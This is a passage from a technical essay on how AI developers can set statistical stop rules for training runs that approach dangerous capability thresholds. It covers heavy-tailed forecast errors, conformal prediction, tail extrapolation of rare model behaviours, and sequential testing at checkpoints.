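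The next table shows the expected cost of continuing in the running example. In the first row, a missed threshold always costs $198 billion. In the other rows, the cost starts at $198 billion at the threshold and doubles with every 5 points of overshoot until it reaches a limit.

| Damage beyond the threshold | Bell curve | Matched t |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $1.2 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Doubles until 50 points past T | $1.9 billion | about $350 billion |
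| Doubles until 100 points past T | $1.9 billion | about $57 trillion |
| Doubles forever | $1.9 billion | infinite |

Halting costs about $2 billion, so with the bell curve the developer may continue in every row, though only narrowly in the last three. With the t distribution it should halt in every row. In the last row it should halt no matter how low its median forecast is, because the expected loss from continuing would still be infinite.

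A limit on damage makes the margin finite, but the margin may still be too large to be practical. If the limit is set at 50 points past T, the maximum damage is about $200 trillion, or 20 million lives at $10 million each, and a developer that used this maximum to set R would need a margin of about 340 points. If the limit is set at 100 points past T, the maximum damage is about two and a half times the value of everyone alive, at the same value per life. Either limit is defensible, depending on whether the developer thinks the worst outcome is a terrible pandemic or human extinction, but the expected damage is more than 150 times greater with the second limit.

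### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman made the infinite case famous in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), where he asked how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in the distant future.

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y be its logarithm. Weitzman starts from a standard utility function in which an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), which equals exp(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

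If Y is normal with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected value of the extra unit, ignoring any discount for time, is exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. But people have to estimate s from a limited number of observations, and averaging over the values of s that fit those observations turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution. Its tail thins only as a power of the loss in Y, while the value of the extra unit rises exponentially with that loss, so the expectation is infinite.

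More data bring the t distribution closer to normal, but its tail still follows a power law for any finite number of observations. Weitzman's theorem doesn't require the original distribution to be normal. That distribution can even have a finite range, as long as its scale is unknown. A developer that assumes normal errors and estimates their spread from past forecasts also faces a power-law tail, but its expected harm is infinite only if it also assumes that harm grows exponentially.

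Weitzman avoided the conclusion that society should give up everything by putting a floor under consumption, which he derived from the amount people would pay to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If civilization is worth 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is worth 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The floor makes the expectation finite, but the largest possible value of an extra unit of consumption is 10,000 at the first floor and a million at the second, so the result depends heavily on the value of civilization, which nobody knows well. Under the theorem, the expectation grows without limit as that assumed value does. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

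### What the critics dispute

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) accepts that there are good reasons to expect a heavy tail, but rejects the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Zero consumption usually means death, which he considers very bad but not infinitely bad. If the value of an extra unit has a maximum, its expectation is finite for any distribution of warming.

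Pindyck compares an exponential distribution with a power law, choosing both so that warming has about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The power law gives a 4.1% chance of exceeding 10°C, against 0.7% for the exponential. But the exponential gives a higher chance of exceeding 3°C, 22% against 16%. He assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises with warming up to some temperature and then stays constant. With η at 2, his formulas give these expected values for that extra unit, where 1 is its value without warming.

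| Value stops rising at | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 50°C | 13.0 | 39.3 |
| Never | 13.0 | infinite |

When the limit is low, the thin tail justifies more precaution than the heavy one. Pindyck concludes that it is misplaced to focus on whether a tail is heavy or thin, since the whole distribution matters. But the right-hand column also supports Weitzman. Pindyck's limit removes the infinity, but the heavy-tailed values still depend on where the limit is set. They more than triple between a limit of 10°C and one of 50°C, while the thin-tailed values barely change.

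Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a practical test of how much the tail matters. For example, a city might ban building within 100 metres of a fault after considering only earthquakes likely enough to happen once a century, then repeat the analysis with thousand-year earthquakes, ten-thousand-year ones and so on. If the distance settles, the tail may be important but the city can still find a best policy. If the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no best policy, a situation Nordhaus calls "strong tail dominance". An AI developer could likewise include ever rarer errors in its calculation of expected damage and check whether its margin settles.

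Nordhaus shows that strong tail dominance requires a tail that is heavy enough given people's aversion to risk. He examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to see whether real disasters meet this condition. Using a round figure of 3 for the power-law exponent, he calculated that strong tail dominance would require risk aversion (η) of at least 4, which he considered higher than people's behavior suggests.

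His data leave less room than that, because the exponent he estimated describes the chance of a fall larger than a given size, while his condition uses the exponent of the density, which is one lower. With this correction, an exponent of 3 requires an η of only 3. For falls of more than 70% he estimated an exponent of 2.36, with a wide margin of error. Pindyck gives the usual range of η as 1.5 to 4. The tail could therefore be heavy enough, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is.

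Nordhaus also objects that the theorem does not model policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, their infinite expected harm would be irrelevant to what anyone should do. Similarly, if rivals would cause the same unlimited harm anyway, halting and continuing both have infinite expected harm, and the developer can compare them only by counting, as before, the harm that its own halt would prevent.

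Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, considers the related objection that even if the first unit transferred to the future is infinitely valuable, the second may not be, so the best total sacrifice can be well below everything people have. Millner replies that this assumes people can transfer consumption with certainty. If their sacrifice only changes the odds, the next unit can be infinitely valuable at every level of spending. In one version of his model, where the chance of warming above a given level falls in proportion to that level and damage grows with the square of warming, welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5.

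He finds the criticism of the utility function more convincing. A more general family of functions gives finite answers under heavy tails, and for plausible settings the tail then has little influence on policy. But the choice of function is an ethical judgment about how bad a catastrophe is. Millner shows that society's valuation of a catastrophe can be infinite even if each person's is finite, because a tiny minority of very cautious people can dominate the total.

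*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that a decision-maker with limited liability can have a finite expected utility even when the expected loss is infinite. The law limits the liability of a developer's shareholders, so their own calculation never requires them to halt at every margin, however wide, even if society's does.

### Test scores and the choice of scale

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so in a narrow sense its forecast errors can't have heavy tails, and their standard deviation always exists. If the forecast is 50%, the score can't exceed it by more than 50 points, so Cantelli's 80-point margin would be meaningless.

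But a limit on the score does not limit ability or harm. Two models that both score 100% may differ greatly in what they can do outside the test. Weitzman and Millner similarly argue that even if physics sets a maximum for warming, the harm may become catastrophic before warming reaches it. Millner remarks that under common damage formulas, people would still have some consumption at temperatures that would boil their blood.

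Changing the scale can also turn a thin tail into a heavy one. Climate scientists sometimes write the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide as

S = 1.2/(1 − f)

where f is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify it. An f of 0.8 gives 6°C, and 0.9 gives 12°C. Millner explains that if the uncertainty about f is normal, S has a power-law tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. Something similar can happen with AI agents. If an agent succeeds at each step of a task with probability q, and the steps are independent, its first failure comes after 1/(1 − q) steps on average. At 99% reliability that is 100 steps, and at 99.9% it is 1,000. An error of less than one point in the score becomes a tenfold error in the length of the task.

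The basic stop rule does not depend on the scale used for capability scores. If the developer converts every score to a new scale that keeps them in the same order, the 99th percentile and the threshold move together, and the chance of crossing stays the same even though the mean, standard deviation, skew and margin in points all change. Expected damage also stays the same, provided the developer converts the damage function along with the scores. Whether expected damage is finite depends on the tail of the harm distribution, whatever units the capability forecast uses.

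The scale still matters in practice because developers assume a convenient shape for the errors and extrapolate from it. Suppose the median forecast is that a model will complete tasks that take a person 4 hours, the threshold is 12 hours, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 2.8 to 5.7 hours. If the developer assumes a bell curve of the same width in hours, the chance of crossing the threshold is about 0.007%. If it assumes a bell curve in the logarithm of hours, so that doubling and halving are equally likely, the chance is 1.6%. At an R of 99, the developer would continue in the first case and halt in the second, even though the evidence about ordinary errors is almost the same in both.

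Forecast errors measured in percentage points are lopsided near 0% and 100%. One remedy is to forecast the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the score as a fraction, and convert back. If the error in log-odds is normal with a standard deviation of one, a forecast with a median of 10% has a 1st percentile of 1% and a 99th percentile of 53%, while one with a median of 90% has a 1st percentile of 47% and a 99th percentile of 99%. A developer that pooled percentage-point errors from easy and hard tests could therefore underestimate the margin needed for a dangerous ability that small models barely show.

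## Estimating the upper quantile from few past forecasts

We have assumed so far that the developer knows how widely its forecast errors spread and how heavy their tail is. In practice it has to estimate both from its own past forecasts, and a company that trains only a few very large models a year has few of those. A short record is enough when R is low, but when R is 99 or more, the developer has to base much of the margin on assumptions about errors that haven't happened yet.

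### Building a record of errors

A developer can add forecasts to its record by backtesting. It picks a past date, makes a forecast using only what it knew then, and subtracts the forecast from the result that followed. It repeats this for other dates and models, then sorts the signed errors from lowest to highest. The upper quantile of this list estimates the margin.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of forecasting benchmark scores on 38 language models. They divided the models by release date into four groups of about equal size, then forecast each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For the best models of their time, the root-mean-square error ranged from 8.2 to 19.7 percentage points, depending on the method. The most accurate method predicted a measure of general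 ability from the release date, then predicted the benchmark score from that measure.

A developer that chooses the method with the best backtest results should expect it to do somewhat worse in future, because part of its lead usually comes from luck. Backtests can also make a method look better than it is because its designers already know how the later models turned out. Forecasts registered before each run avoid both problems, but they accumulate only as fast as the runs do.

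### How many forecasts a guarantee needs

Suppose a developer has ten past errors, in points on its capability scale:

−9, −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2, 3, 7, 11

The forecast for the next run is 50, and the threshold is 70. If nothing distinguishes the next run from the ten earlier ones, each of the eleven errors is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that the next error will exceed 11, the largest so far, is therefore 1/11, or about 9%. This holds for any shape of distribution, including heavy-tailed ones.

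With n past errors, the chance is 1/(n + 1). The stop rule allows a chance of at most 1/(1 + R), so the largest past error is a sufficient margin only if

1/(n + 1) ≤ 1/(1 + R), which means n ≥ R

A developer with an R of 99 therefore needs at least 99 comparable forecasts, which would take almost 25 years to collect at four large runs a year. Ten forecasts are enough only for an R of 10 or less.

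Statisticians have turned this argument into a general method called conformal prediction, which puts a guaranteed range around any forecast without assuming how the errors are distributed. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) states the usual version. Suppose there are n past errors and the user accepts a probability α of a miss. With the errors ranked from smallest to largest, the margin is the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 errors and an α of 1%, that is the 198th, the second largest. With ten errors and the same α, the rank is 11, but there are only ten errors, so the method can guarantee only an infinite margin.

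The guarantee is an average over all the records that the developer might have collected. With 99 past errors, there is a 37% chance that the largest is so small that the next error has more than a 1% chance of exceeding it. A developer comparing expected costs can accept this, because only the average probability enters the calculation. A regulator that wanted to be 95% sure that the true chance was at most 1% would need 299 past errors.

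### Which past errors count

These estimates rely on the errors being exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable they are. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but errors that grow from year to year are not, because the newest is more likely than the others to be the largest.

Large training runs may not meet this condition, because each tends to use more compute than any before it. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to forecasts of loss, concludes that the calibration cases must lie along the axis that the forecaster is extrapolating. A developer extrapolating from small runs to one a thousand times larger should collect errors from past forecasts that extrapolated about as far. Errors from forecasts of runs only ten times larger will probably be too small.

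Pooling errors from many benchmarks adds less information than the number of errors suggests, because a training improvement that lifts one score in a run usually lifts others too. Five past runs with 20 tests each would give 100 errors, enough to reach 99. But if errors within a run have a correlation of 0.5, those 100 estimate the developer's average error only about as precisely as 9 or 10 independent errors would. For rare surprises that affect a whole run, the number of runs matters more than the number of tests.

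A developer can also produce a misleadingly narrow range by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from its small training runs, refitting the curve to each, and taking the spread of the resulting forecasts as its uncertainty. *Practical Scaling Laws* warns against this because the range shrinks as the number of runs in the fit grows. The spread measures how precisely the runs determine the curve, but the next model's result can differ even from a perfectly known curve. For example, if single results scatter around an average with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average of 100 results has a standard error of 0.8 points. A developer that used 0.8 as its forecast uncertainty would set a margin of 1.9 points at an R of 99, when it needs about 19.

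### The price of a short record

A developer can use fewer than R forecasts if it assumes that the errors are normal. It still has to estimate their mean and standard deviation, and the uncertainty in those estimates requires a wider margin.

Let s be the standard deviation of n past errors. The developer first corrects for bias by adding the average past error to its forecast. What remains of the next error has a variance 1 + 1/n times that of a single error, because the average is itself uncertain. As in Weitzman's argument, having to estimate the standard deviation replaces the bell curve with a Student's t distribution, here with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The margin is therefore

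m = t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t is the R/(1 + R) quantile of that distribution. The table gives the margin as a multiple of s.

| Past errors | R = 9 | R = 99 | R = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 8.0 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.96 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Spread known exactly | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 |

Five past forecasts are almost enough when R is 9, but when R is 999 the margin must be two and a half times as large as it would be if the spread were known. If a developer with five past errors uses the known-spread multiplier of 2.33, the next error will exceed its margin about 5% of the time instead of 1%.

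The ten errors listed above have a mean of zero and an s of 6.0, so the margin at an R of 99 is 17.8 points. The 99th percentile is then 67.8, just under the threshold of 70, and the developer may continue. But this assumes the errors are normal. If they have the heavier tail that needed a margin of 4.00 instead of 2.33, the developer needs a margin of 24 points even if it knows the spread exactly, so it should halt. Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, would require about 60 points.

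Ten errors are too few to determine which shape is right. Under the matched t distribution from the earlier comparison, only 3.3% of errors exceed 20 points, so about 71% of ten-error records would contain none that large.

### Extending the tail beyond the record

Engineers who build sea walls face the same problem when they have a century of tide records and want to withstand a thousand-year flood. Extreme value theory gives them a way to extrapolate. For a wide class of distributions, the part of the tail beyond a high enough level u approaches one family of curves, whatever the middle looks like:

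P(error > u + x) = q × (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here q is the share of errors above u, β is a scale in points, and ξ sets the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes q × exp(−x/β), an exponential tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/ξ, and when ξ is negative, there is a largest possible error.

Suppose a developer has 100 past forecast errors, enough to estimate the margin for an R of 99 but not for an R of 999. Ten of the errors exceed 10 points, by an average of 4 points. The next table shows the margins in points for two tail distributions that fit these data.

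| Tail beyond 10 points | R = 99 | R = 999 | R = 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ξ = 0) | 19 | 28 | 38 |
| Power law (ξ = 1/3) | 19 | 39 | 82 |

The two rows agree within the range of the recorded errors but diverge quickly beyond it. To choose between them, the developer has to estimate ξ, and the standard error of that estimate is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k for k errors above the level. With ten such errors, the standard error is 0.3 to 0.4, about as large as the difference in ξ between the two rows. Extreme value theory lets the developer estimate the quantile without n ≥ R, but it replaces the missing data with an assumption about ξ.

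### Forecasting rare behavior from ordinary tests

The best test of tail extrapolation in AI concerns the behavior of a finished model rather than the outcome of a training run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked how a model would behave once it answered far more queries than its testers had tried. A query that the model almost always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and among enough queries, some will be much more likely to produce one than any in the test set.

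The method uses the probability p that the model produces the harmful answer to each query, converted to the score −log(−log p). The tail of the scores is assumed to be exponential, so a straight line is fitted to the logarithm of the tail probability for the ten highest scores and then extended. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore divides −log p for the worst query by a constant. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth worst produces the harmful answer once in 100 million attempts and the worst once in 10,000. In base 10, −log p has halved from 8 to 4, so the method forecasts 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000.

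They tried this on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one particular harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true worst case, compared with 72% across all their settings for this task.

For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The bell curve's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Its average error on a base-10 logarithmic scale was 2.4, compared with 1.7. The gap was much wider when they forecast how often queries would elicit the harmful content with more than a given probability, with the tail method typically off by a factor of about 6 and the bell curve by a factor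 of 2,000 or more. A curve fitted to the bulk of the data can therefore be badly wrong in the tail.

The tail method still makes large errors. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten and the average logarithmic error was 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 3,000. Most of these misses involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they list adding uncertainty estimates as a future improvement.

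### Why the tail method usually errs on the safe side

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the method's error into three parts, due to the randomness of the top scores, the curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of failure that the test set misses.

The randomness of the top scores makes the forecast too high on average, even when the tail is exactly exponential. This is partly because the fit treats the scores as exact and the ranks as noisy, when the noise is in the scores. The fitted line is therefore too flat and reaches any given rarity at too high a score. With the ten highest scores, the average forecast exceeds the actual worst case by 1.53β when the deployment is 100 times larger than the test set, and by 2.26β when it is 1,000 times larger, where β is the scale of the exponential tail. A million simulated trials at each ratio agreed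 closely with the calculation. If the developer with 100 past errors used this method to estimate its 99.9th percentile, its margin would be between 5 and 6 points too large on average, which is acceptable when missing a threshold is so much worse than a false alarm.

Curvature can increase or reduce this safety, because tails thinner than exponential raise the forecast further and heavier tails lower it. For a power-law tail, the remaining error doesn't vanish even with a large test set. Schwarzer and Niekum examined a million real chatbot conversations and found that the shape of the tail differed greatly between measures of risk, and also between test sets of different sizes. The assumption of an exponential tail therefore needs to be checked.

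The dangerous case is a rare kind of failure that is absent from the test set. If a fraction ε of queries belongs to it, the chance that m test queries include none while N real ones include at least one is about

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

One experiment used a program trained to cross a small grid, where about 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps. With 96 layouts in the test set and 1,920 in deployment, the formula gives an 82% chance that traps appear only in deployment. When this happens, the forecast is based entirely on easy layouts and is too low. In an illustration with a language model told to keep a password secret, the method estimated that the worst prompt had about a 35% chance of extracting it, but the true figure was about 93%.

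One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its failures follow a predictable curve. This reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only about 1.4-fold in one with 8 billion, on three trial runs. A developer has no comparable way to make its next training run more predictable.

Stop rules differ from tests of a finished model mainly in how much data is available. Testers can try thousands of queries, but a developer has perhaps a few dozen comparable runs. The lesson about rare kinds of failure still applies. Suppose that one run in 50 produces a breakthrough that takes the model past the threshold. A record of 20 runs will contain no such breakthrough about 67% of the time, and any curve fitted to it will then be too low. When R is 99, the limit is a 1% chance of crossing, so the 2% chance in this example is twice the limit.

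### Measured coverage

Researchers with much more data can estimate an upper quantile directly. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used benchmark scores from thousands of fine-tuned public models to estimate the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve using quantile regression, which minimises pinball loss. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, for example, they estimated the 98th percentile at 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

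They fitted the curve to models from one period and counted how many from the next period scored above it. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is impressive for a forecast, but the intended share above the curve is only 2%, so the true share could be anything from zero to 4%. The 98th percentile is appropriate when R is 49. At that R, if the real chance of crossing were 4%, the expected loss from continuing would be about twice that from halting.

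The 80% range from Hu and colleagues' neural network came similarly close to its target, though a version without loss data covered only 74.6% of the results. An error of 2 or 3 percentage points hardly matters for an 80% range, but the same error would turn a 1% risk into 3% or 4%. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also produces ranges, predicting untested models from the results of smaller models in the same family. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) trains a network to extrapolate learning curves that sometimes change direction, and reports better uncertainty estimates than those from standard Bayesian methods.

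The quantile curves of Zhang and colleagues don't transfer easily to a single large run. They tested the curves only at levels of compute that earlier models had already covered, while a developer's largest run usually uses more compute than its previous ones. Their thousands of models also descend from a few dozen base models, and almost 200 models from one three-month period were built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The curves therefore largely describe how much results vary between fine-tuners. A leading developer with unusually good methods might be near the 98th percentile of that population every time.

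### When the method changes

The most serious weakness of any record of past forecast errors is that a new training method can make it irrelevant. All the techniques above assume that the next error will come from the same process as the earlier ones, but developers are constantly trying to improve their training methods.

The mathematics benchmark shows how fast an upper quantile can go out of date. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for models with 13 billion parameters, the 98th percentile was 3% at the earliest date in their data and 94% at the latest. They note that a new kind of training would put too many models above the old curve, which would then need refitting. Refitting is a sensible way to maintain a forecast for the whole field, but the warning comes too late for a developer whose next run is the one that crosses the threshold. New methods don't always make old curves obsolete.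 On the other benchmarks, curves fitted to older models still held for most models released up to March 2026.

Pimpale and colleagues encountered the problem while writing their paper. Their method forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and simpler agents 54%. The method did not account for models, beginning with OpenAI's o1, that improve by doing more computation before they answer, so Pimpale and colleagues warned that the forecasts might be too low. Better elicitation can have an equally large effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple set of tools and 62% with the best public one. This 29-point difference is more than three times the typical error of their best method in backtests, although those used other benchmarks.

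A developer can include this possibility in its estimate. Let h be the probability that the next run differs so much from earlier ones that the record no longer applies, c the chance of crossing the threshold in that case, and p_old the chance of crossing according to the record. Then

p = (1 − h) × p_old + h × c

If h is 10% and c is 20%, the second term alone is 2%, and at an R of 99 the developer should halt even if the risk estimated from the record is zero. Another thousand forecasts of the old kind wouldn't change that. The developer can reduce h by trying the new method on a series of small runs and starting a new record, but that record will have very few forecast errors to estimate from.

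The developer can also keep a separate record of the runs that introduced a new method, and treat the next change of method as one more draw from that list. This restores some exchangeability, but the list will be short. With five such runs, the next error has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding the largest so far, which supports an R of 5. To act on an R of 99, the developer has to rely on its own judgement of h and c.

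## Deciding again at checkpoints during the run

A developer can test the partly trained model at each checkpoint and forecast only as far as the next one, instead of forecasting the whole run at once. Short forecasts have smaller errors, and the developer can record them faster. With four large runs a year and ten checkpoints in each, it would collect 99 errors in about two and a half years instead of almost 25. Errors from the same run are rarely independent, though, so each would add less information.

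### The rule for one interval

Suppose the model measures m at a checkpoint, and the developer expects training up to the next checkpoint to add g points, with a standard deviation of s. If the gain follows a bell curve, training may continue when

m + g + z·s < T

where z is the number of standard deviations that R requires, which is 2.33 at an R of 99. The left-hand side is the upper quantile of capability at the next checkpoint.

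Suppose the model scores 58, the threshold T is 70, and the next interval adds 6 points on average with a standard deviation of 3. The 99th percentile of the score at the next checkpoint is 58 + 6 + 2.33 × 3 = 71, which is above T, so the developer should halt. The chance that the score will be above T at that checkpoint is 2.3%.

Now suppose the developer has the same model but plans to test it again halfway through the interval. The expected gain by then is 3 points. The standard deviation is 3/√2 = 2.1, because the variances of independent gains add. The 99th percentile is 58 + 3 + 2.33 × 2.1 = 65.9, so training may continue, with only about a 1 in 90,000 chance of crossing the threshold before the test.

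The developer could have shortened the interval by just a tenth. The table gives the longest interval the rule allows as the model approaches the threshold.

| Model measures | Points below T | Longest interval, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 12 | 90% |
| 61 | 9 | 60% |
| 64 | 6 | 33% |
| 67 | 3 | 11% |
| 69 | 1 | 2% |

Tests have to come much closer together near the threshold. Effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, is a more reliable unit for spacing them than days, because a day of training adds more ability when the developer uses more chips or a better algorithm.

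A test halfway through the run is valuable because the developer can act on the result. Suppose the run ends after the original interval, a missed threshold costs $198 billion, and halting costs $2 billion whether or not the model would have crossed. Continuing without a test has an expected cost of $4.5 billion. With a test halfway, the developer finishes the run if the model then measures less than 62.1, which has a 69% chance, and otherwise halts. This lowers the chance of crossing from 2.3% to 0.13%. The expected cost falls to about $0.9 billion, most of which comes from the 31% chance of halting at the test. About 93% of those halts would be false alarms, but the expected cost is more than $1 billion lower than the cost of halting at the start.

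### Imperfect tests and sudden jumps

This example assumes that the test measures capability exactly. If the measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points, the combined standard deviation over the half interval is √(2.1² + 4²) = 4.5 points. The 99th percentile rises to 71.5, and the developer should halt after all. Shortening the interval doesn't reduce the measurement error. If that error has a standard deviation of 5.2 points or more, the developer has to halt immediately, because there is already more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

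Repeated testing reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce an error that every test shares. If poor elicitation makes the model look 5 points weaker than it is at one checkpoint, the same will probably happen at every other checkpoint, and the developer will see a smooth, reassuring curve that is 5 points too low.

The example also assumes that gains in successive intervals are independent, but a model that improves quickly in one interval may well do so again in the next. Suppose the model gains 4 points in the first half instead of 3 and now scores 62. If the developer still expects 3 points from the second half, the 99th percentile is 69.9 and training may continue. If the developer expects another 4 points with the same spread, the 99th percentile is 70.9 and training should halt.

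Sudden jumps are a bigger problem for the rule. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the model gains an extra 15 points at some moment during the original interval. Over half the interval the chance is 1.5%, so the developer should halt, although the bell curve put the risk at 1 in 90,000. Over a quarter of the interval the chance is 0.75%, so the rule allows training to continue, even though the risk over all four quarters is still 3%. Frequent tests can catch a gradual rise before it reaches the threshold, but they detect a jump from well below the threshold to well above it only after it has happened. They do let the developer discover the jump sooner and secure the model.

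### How small risks add up

A developer could use this loophole without meaning to. If it accepts a 1% chance of crossing in each of ten independent intervals, the chance of crossing at some point in the run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%. That is too much risk when R is 99 if the benefit comes only once, when the run is finished.

The developer should therefore judge the whole plan for the rest of the run. Let A be the chance that the plan ends in a missed threshold and B the chance that the run finishes safely. In all other cases the developer halts later and pays the cost of halting then. With C_M and C_F as before, continuing is better than halting now if

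C_M·A + C_F·(1 − A − B) < C_F, which is the same as R·A < A + B

In the plan with one test halfway, R·A is 0.13 and A + B is 0.69, so the developer should continue. If the chance of finishing were only 50%, A would have to be below about 0.5% to justify continuing. If the developer is almost certain to halt before the end, it should halt now, unless the partly trained model is useful in itself.

A simpler, rougher method is to set one limit for the whole run and divide it among the intervals. With a 1% limit and ten intervals, each interval gets about 0.1%, which raises z from 2.33 to 3.09. In the example, the 99.9th percentile after half an interval is 67.6, so the developer could still continue.

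False alarms accumulate in the same way. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly showing that a safe model has crossed, ten independent tests have a 9.6% chance of producing at least one false alarm. That chance is lower if the tests' errors are positively correlated. The developer could demand stronger evidence before each halt, but it would then miss more real crossings. Pausing to test again after an alarming result is usually better, since a pause of a few days costs far less than abandoning the run.

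### What tests cost

Suppose a large run uses $115 million of computing a week, as in the earlier example of an abandoned run. Each two-day pause for testing then wastes about $33 million, and ten pauses cost $330 million. That is much less than the $1 billion saved by the single test halfway, but the model in that test was near the threshold. Extra tests are mostly wasted on a model far below it.

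The developer can avoid idle chips by testing a saved copy while training continues, but the result is out of date when it arrives. Suppose the developer saves a copy twice per original interval, and each test takes a fifth of that interval. After the result for one copy arrives, the model will train until the result for the next copy arrives, so the forecast has to cover 70% of the original interval, counted from when the developer saved the first copy. In the example, that raises the 99th percentile from 65.9 to 68.0.

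Hard tests are also expensive to run. In *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, Bova (2025) estimated that testing an AI on a task costs about twice as much when the task takes a person twice as long. He then simulated tests every three months on successive AI systems, with a threshold at tasks that take people roughly two weeks. When the budget was short, the testers dropped the hardest tasks first. As a result, a score that weighted successes by difficulty often showed the systems crossing the threshold late or not at all. An estimate based on an S-shaped curve relating success to task length had no such delay.

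That result favors curve fitting, but the simulated systems followed the same kind of curve that the estimate assumed. A real model could depart from that curve by suddenly becoming good at long tasks, and the testers would have dropped the tasks that would reveal the change. A developer that wants frequent tests could run cheap ones at every checkpoint and save the full set for when the model nears the threshold, if the cheap ones give enough warning.

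### How much evidence to collect before deciding

A developer that pauses to test again needs to know when to stop testing. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a method for factories that inspected goods one at a time. The inspector adds up the evidence after each test and stops as soon as it is strong enough to accept or reject the batch, so the number of tests isn't fixed in advance.

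Wald measures evidence by the likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far if the model is dangerous divided by their probability if it is safe. Let α be the acceptable chance of a false alarm when the model is safe, and β the acceptable chance of a miss when it is dangerous. The developer halts when the ratio rises to (1 − β)/α and clears the model when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). The upper limit works because a dangerous model has a probability of 1 − β of producing results that lead to a halt. Each of those results is at least (1 − β)/α times less likely for a safe model, so the chance of halting a safe model is at most α.

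Because a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the developer might accept a false-alarm rate (α) of 10% but a miss rate (β) of only 0.1%. It should then halt when the evidence favors danger by 0.999/0.1, or about 10 to 1, and clear the model when the evidence favors safety by 0.9/0.001, or 900 to 1.

Suppose a dangerous model would complete half of a set of hacking tasks and a safe one only a tenth. Each success multiplies the ratio by 5, and each failure divides it by 1.8. Two successes at the start halt the run, but clearing it takes 12 failures in a row. On average, the test takes about 18 tasks if the model is safe and about 6 if it is dangerous. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

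The method requires independent results and a model that doesn't change during the test, so the developer has to test a saved copy. The developer should also keep training paused during the test if the chance that the model is already dangerous exceeds the stop rule's limit. A false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for automatically abandoning runs, since ten independent tests of safe models would produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time. That rate is more reasonable if an alarm only leads to a longer pause and a different kind of test.

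Wald's error rates also don't give the probability that the model is dangerous, because that depends on what the developer believed beforehand. When R is 99, the limit on the odds of danger is 1 to 99. A developer who started with a 10% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 9, needs evidence of 11 to 1 in favor of safety to reach that limit. A developer who started at even odds needs evidence of 99 to 1.

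### How much a clean test can clear

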